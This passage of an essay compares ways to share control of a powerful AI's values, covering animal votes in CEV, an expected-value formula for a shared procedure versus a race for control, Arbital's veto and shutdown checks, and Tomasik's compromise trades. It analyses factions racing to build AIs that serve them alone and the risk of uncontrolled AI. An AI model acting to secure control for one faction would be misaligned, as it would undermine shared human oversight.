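In the discussion that followed in 2025, Oliver Habryka replied that proposals to include animals in CEV confuse morality with game theory. He argued that each person would ideally like the AI to extrapolate only their own volition. If someone cares about pigs, their extrapolated volition will reflect this without the pigs having votes. In his view, CEV covers all humans because humans will decide what AI cares about and so need to make a deal with each other, but they don't need to make one with pigs. He also saw no need to make an irreversible decision about animals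 now, since people could wait until they were much wiser.

Habryka is right that an AI that followed only Ruth's values would not need to consult pigs. But when the AI combines her values with those of eight billion other people, giving pigs votes would probably add votes to her side. She could support this, and Tom could oppose it, purely out of self-interest.

Other participants thought inclusion was a moral matter. If only a quarter of the thinking, feeling beings in a society were human, an AI that consulted only the humans would seem plainly unjust. Waiting to include the others might not work, because once the AI followed human volitions, other beings would get a say of their own only if idealised humans gave them one. One participant compared this to extrapolating only Americans' volitions and hoping they would care about foreigners. Someone objected by asking whether anybody would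 prefer a CEV that was half human and half spider, since spiders might value a future full of prey dissolving in webs.

One participant accepted that CEV was a bargain but denied that it would lead to equal votes. This participant argued that heads of state and employees of AI companies would have far more influence over a real negotiation than Ruth, and knew of no bargain that had ever weighted everyone in the world equally. Habryka answered that a simple rule is easier to agree on and to check in an AI's instructions, and that a quarrel over the details could set off a race that everyone would lose. Another participant thought that ordinary people should insist on equality because the powerful will try to get more. On this view, if vegans demand votes for animals, ancestor worshippers for the dead and others for trees, the weak will never unite and the powerful will get their way.

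This last argument gives Ruth a good reason not to make votes for animals a condition of her support. But Habryka's account doesn't fully explain Arbital's proposed list of voters. Babies and uncontacted tribes, like pigs, can't stop the project, and Arbital includes them partly because it would be unkind to leave them out. Once the builders have admitted some voters out of kindness, they can't dismiss the case for pigs as a confusion about game theory. They can still say that a longer list would break up the coalition, and Ruth could accept this and still think the shorter list unjust.

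### When a shared outcome is better than a contest

Suppose the alternative to a shared procedure is a contest in which each faction tries to build an AI that follows it alone. Ruth gives her own faction's victory a value of 1, and gives ruin, such as an AI that nobody controls, a value of 0. Let r be the chance that the contest ruins everything, p her chance of winning if it doesn't, and v the value to her of someone else's victory. If the shared procedure is worth s to her on average, she should prefer it when

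s > (1 − r)(p + (1 − p)v)

The right-hand side is what she can expect from the contest, which is her disagreement point. If r is 0.3, p is 0.1 and v is 0.2, it equals 0.7 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.20. The table shows how this threshold changes.

| Position in the contest | r | p | v | Shared outcome must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to win, dangerous contest | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
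| Likely to win, fairly safe contest | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| Likely to win, dangerous contest | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Unlikely to win, but would be happy with most winners | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| Unlikely to win, and a rival's victory is as bad as her own is good | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.56 |

Ruth should accept a shared outcome even if it is worth only a little over a fifth as much to her as winning. The head of a leading AI company might reasonably refuse one worth four fifths as much as winning. Someone with a 90% chance of winning would accept an outcome worth half as much only if they believed the contest was about 46% likely to end in ruin. So the people whose agreement matters most have the weakest selfish reason to give it, and evidence that the contest is dangerous may persuade them more than an appeal to equality. They might also agree because they care about fairness,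 which would make a shared outcome worth more to them.

Someone who would be happy with most winners has a fairly high threshold for accepting a shared procedure, but the procedure may still meet it easily. If she likes what most factions would do alone, she will probably also like what they would do together.

People who think value is fragile will put v close to 0. Habryka argues for a higher figure in a 2026 post, *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, even though he thinks Putin has done terrible things. In his view, dictators commit most of their cruelties to stay in power, and a dictator who was safe, well informed and wiser would have little reason to continue. Such a dictator would still have friends and a sense of beauty, and would probably want a world of flourishing people. The dictator might have personal enemies tortured forever, but Habryka thinks very few people would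 create trillions of new victims. Habryka also expects little accidental suffering, because the most efficient way to produce meat would be to grow cells that have no mind.

One commenter replied that some people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake, and that a religious zealot might still want a hell after learning there was no God. A selfish ruler might also use nearly everything within reach to prolong his own life and let only a small circle of other people exist. This commenter thought Putin controlling a powerful AI would be worse than extinction, which would make v negative. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about what idealised dictators want, and Ruth could reasonably choose a figure anywhere in this range.

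If v is negative, say −1, Ruth should accept almost any shared outcome to avoid a rival's victory, but she would also prefer ruin to that victory. Suppose she expects the shared outcome to be somewhat bad, at −0.2. She should still choose it when the chance of ruin is 30%, but above 75% she should choose the contest, because her rivals would then seldom win. Tomasik's remark about paperclips follows the same reasoning. Everyone else would find this alarming, and has good reason to offer people like him firm protections against extreme suffering, so that those people value a shared outcome more than ruin.

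The formula includes a risk of ruin only for the contest, but a shared project could also lose control of its AI. If both were equally likely to end in ruin, the danger would no longer be a reason to share, and in the first row of the table Ruth would need a shared outcome worth more than 0.28. That threshold is still low, but the favourite's would be 0.92.

### Checks on the result, and the temptation they create

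People who could win a contest for control might agree to share it if they could still stop a disastrous result. In Arbital's case of a 90% majority that wants to hurt artificial people, the usual reasons for giving up control don't apply. The builders could hardly give it up out of fairness when the artificial people would be the victims. They also wouldn't betray their supporters by keeping control, because the case assumes that the 90% had not supported the project.

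Arbital's solution is the yes-or-no vote by the contributors' extrapolated volitions. If they vote no, the procedure runs again without people's uncaring parts, and if that fails too, the system shuts down. Ruth might value such a check. Suppose the shared procedure has an 80% chance of an outcome worth 0.5 to her and a 20% chance of one worth −1, for an average of 0.2. If the contributors reject every bad outcome and a shutdown is worth 0, the average rises to 0.4. But if they also reject half of the good outcomes because they hope for something that suits them better, the average falls back to 0.2, the same as without the check.

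To prevent this, Arbital would have the AI remove from the extrapolated contributors any thought that the fallback or a later attempt might be preferable. The AI would also remove worries about the check from its extrapolation of everyone else, so that the contributors could not influence the result merely by having a veto. Both rules require the AI to edit people's reasoning very precisely, and Ruth would have to trust the contributors to write the rules honestly.

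Living people who look at the result are harder to restrain. They may be tempted to override the procedure if they see that they are about to lose, but without looking they may miss an error that kills everyone. Arbital suggests, among other options, that a single volunteer look at the result in a room with explosives that go off if the volunteer rejects it. After a rejection, the builders would learn only that they should stop, which would limit what they could do with it, but the volunteer would be under great pressure to approve.

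Ruth should also read the fallback's rule about uncaring parts closely. Arbital describes it as poetic justice, because people who think it acceptable to act alone can't easily complain when the builders do the same. But if idealised Ruth would close every pig farm without consulting the farmers, the rule, read strictly, might remove the part of her that most wants to help pigs. She would want the rule to specify whether concern for pigs counts as concern for others.

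Thomas Cederborg would require that people have a say over other people's wishes about them. This rule would protect someone who had contributed nothing and so had no vote on the result. It could therefore make a shared procedure acceptable to members of unpopular minorities, and most people would give up little, since few need to harm anyone to get what they want. But the rule does not cover pigs, and Ruth's own safety was never her main reason for hesitating.

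### Trading with people who keep their own values

A shared procedure idealises people before combining their values. People could instead keep the values they have and trade with each other, as Moorhouse and MacAskill hope those with different goals will do. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives an example close to Ruth's cause. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering even if most habitats disappear. If each group has an even chance of controlling the first very powerful AI, and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, then each can expect 50 from fighting.

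But the ecologists may care more about a variety of species and large, majestic animals than about the number of termites. Some might even be satisfied with lifelike robots that don't suffer. The welfarists could therefore offer to remove 60% of the animals that suffer, choosing those that the ecologists would miss least. If the ecologists considered what remained about 60% as good as complete victory, both groups would get 60 for certain.

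This suits the starting-values standard well, because Ruth would not have to become a different person or approve of what the ecologists want. Tomasik stresses that compromise makes sense even with people whose goals one dislikes. He has serious reservations about humans settling space, but he would let others pursue it and hope that in return they would maintain safeguards against future suffering.

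But trade gives more to people who have more to offer. Tomasik thinks a bargain will roughly follow each side's chance of winning if they fought, and he sees no way to avoid this. If Ruth's movement is small but growing, it might get better terms by waiting, but it could also end up with worse ones. He compares this to Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. Pigs have nothing to offer, so they depend on what Ruth is willing to give up for them.

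Overconfidence can also lead both sides to reject a good compromise. If each group in the example thought it had a 70% chance of winning, each would expect 70 from a contest and reject the compromise worth 60. If they also saw a 20% chance that fighting would ruin everything, each would expect 56 and accept. Tomasik suspects that similar overconfidence explains why opposing charities rarely agree to redirect the money they spend against each other, since each may think its own money does more than its opponent's. Toby Ord proposed in 2008 that groups for and against gun control should each give part of their budgets to a cause they both support, but Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that arranges this.

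Some values make trade difficult even when nobody is overconfident. Suppose someone thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size, and wants to turn all the matter in reach, M, into one brain. Half the matter would give her M²/4, but an even chance of all of it is worth M²/2, so she would rather gamble than share. Other people hold values sacred, and offering them money makes them less willing to compromise. Tomasik notes that they may still give up one sacred value for another. Ruth might refuse any payment to ignore factory farms, but agree to leave a forest alone if the ecologists help her close the farms.

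A trade also has to last. Tomasik advises people who want to reduce suffering to cooperate first and withdraw their help for a while if others don't return it. This works when the parties deal with each other repeatedly, but they may race for the first powerful AI only once. If they had already spread to distant galaxies, neither could easily check what the other was doing. He therefore thinks they should divide the territory, or agree on what to send everywhere, before anyone leaves. Even then, they would need AIs that kept the same goals for billions of years, which he expects to be very hard to build.

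Center on Long-Term Risk's *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* considers bringing people of different moral views together so that they sympathise with each other and perhaps adopt some of each other's views. It also raises the question of whether this would be compromise or just a new morality that blends the old ones. Ruth can make a deal with the ecologists while still wanting what she wanted before and knowing what she has given up. But if she spends years among them and comes to love untouched forests, she may be entirely satisfied with an outcome she would have resisted at the start. By her starting values, she would have made a concession and may have received nothing for it.

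### Fixed limits with room for disagreement

Another way to make a shared system acceptable is to fix some rules that no vote, bargain or idealisation can change. The 2026 paper *Position*, by Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan, treats competence as the AI's aim, and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as limits on how it may pursue that aim. The AI can refuse if it can't help someone within those limits.

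Above this minimum, Kazeev and Phan want AI to adapt to people's differences. It should follow local customs in matters such as language and formality, but it should not treat bribery as acceptable just because it is common somewhere. Where people reasonably disagree about values, as they do about economic growth and conservation, it should present the range of reasonable views and fit its advice to the person. They consider a disagreement acceptable if no external standard settles it and the AI can support either side without breaking the limits.

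Ruth could count on the AI to tell Tom the truth about pigs without having to guess what idealised humanity wants. But the evidence can't settle how much the pigs' distress should count against his livelihood, so under the paper's test this would probably be a reasonable disagreement.

Kazeev and Phan consider the objection that their limits are Western values in disguise. They reply that each limit depends on something other than people's preferences. A statement is accurate if it matches reality, for example, and honest if it matches the AI's own beliefs. This is a good defence of accuracy and honesty, but the limits may not exclude everything Kazeev and Phan want to exclude. They object to an AI that endorses hitting children, which they say is still lawful in the home in over 130 jurisdictions. Accuracy would require the AI to tell parents about the harm, but the lawfulness requirement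 would not stop it from helping them where the law allows the practice. The requirement also would not stop the AI from helping with pig farming, which is lawful almost everywhere.

Ruth could ask for a further rule against cruelty to animals. Tom would need to agree to it, and he might want a rule protecting farmers in return. Other groups would then ask for their own rules, and each addition would give someone else a reason to refuse. The proposed limits are easier to accept partly because they leave most disagreements about values open, including the one between Ruth and Tom.
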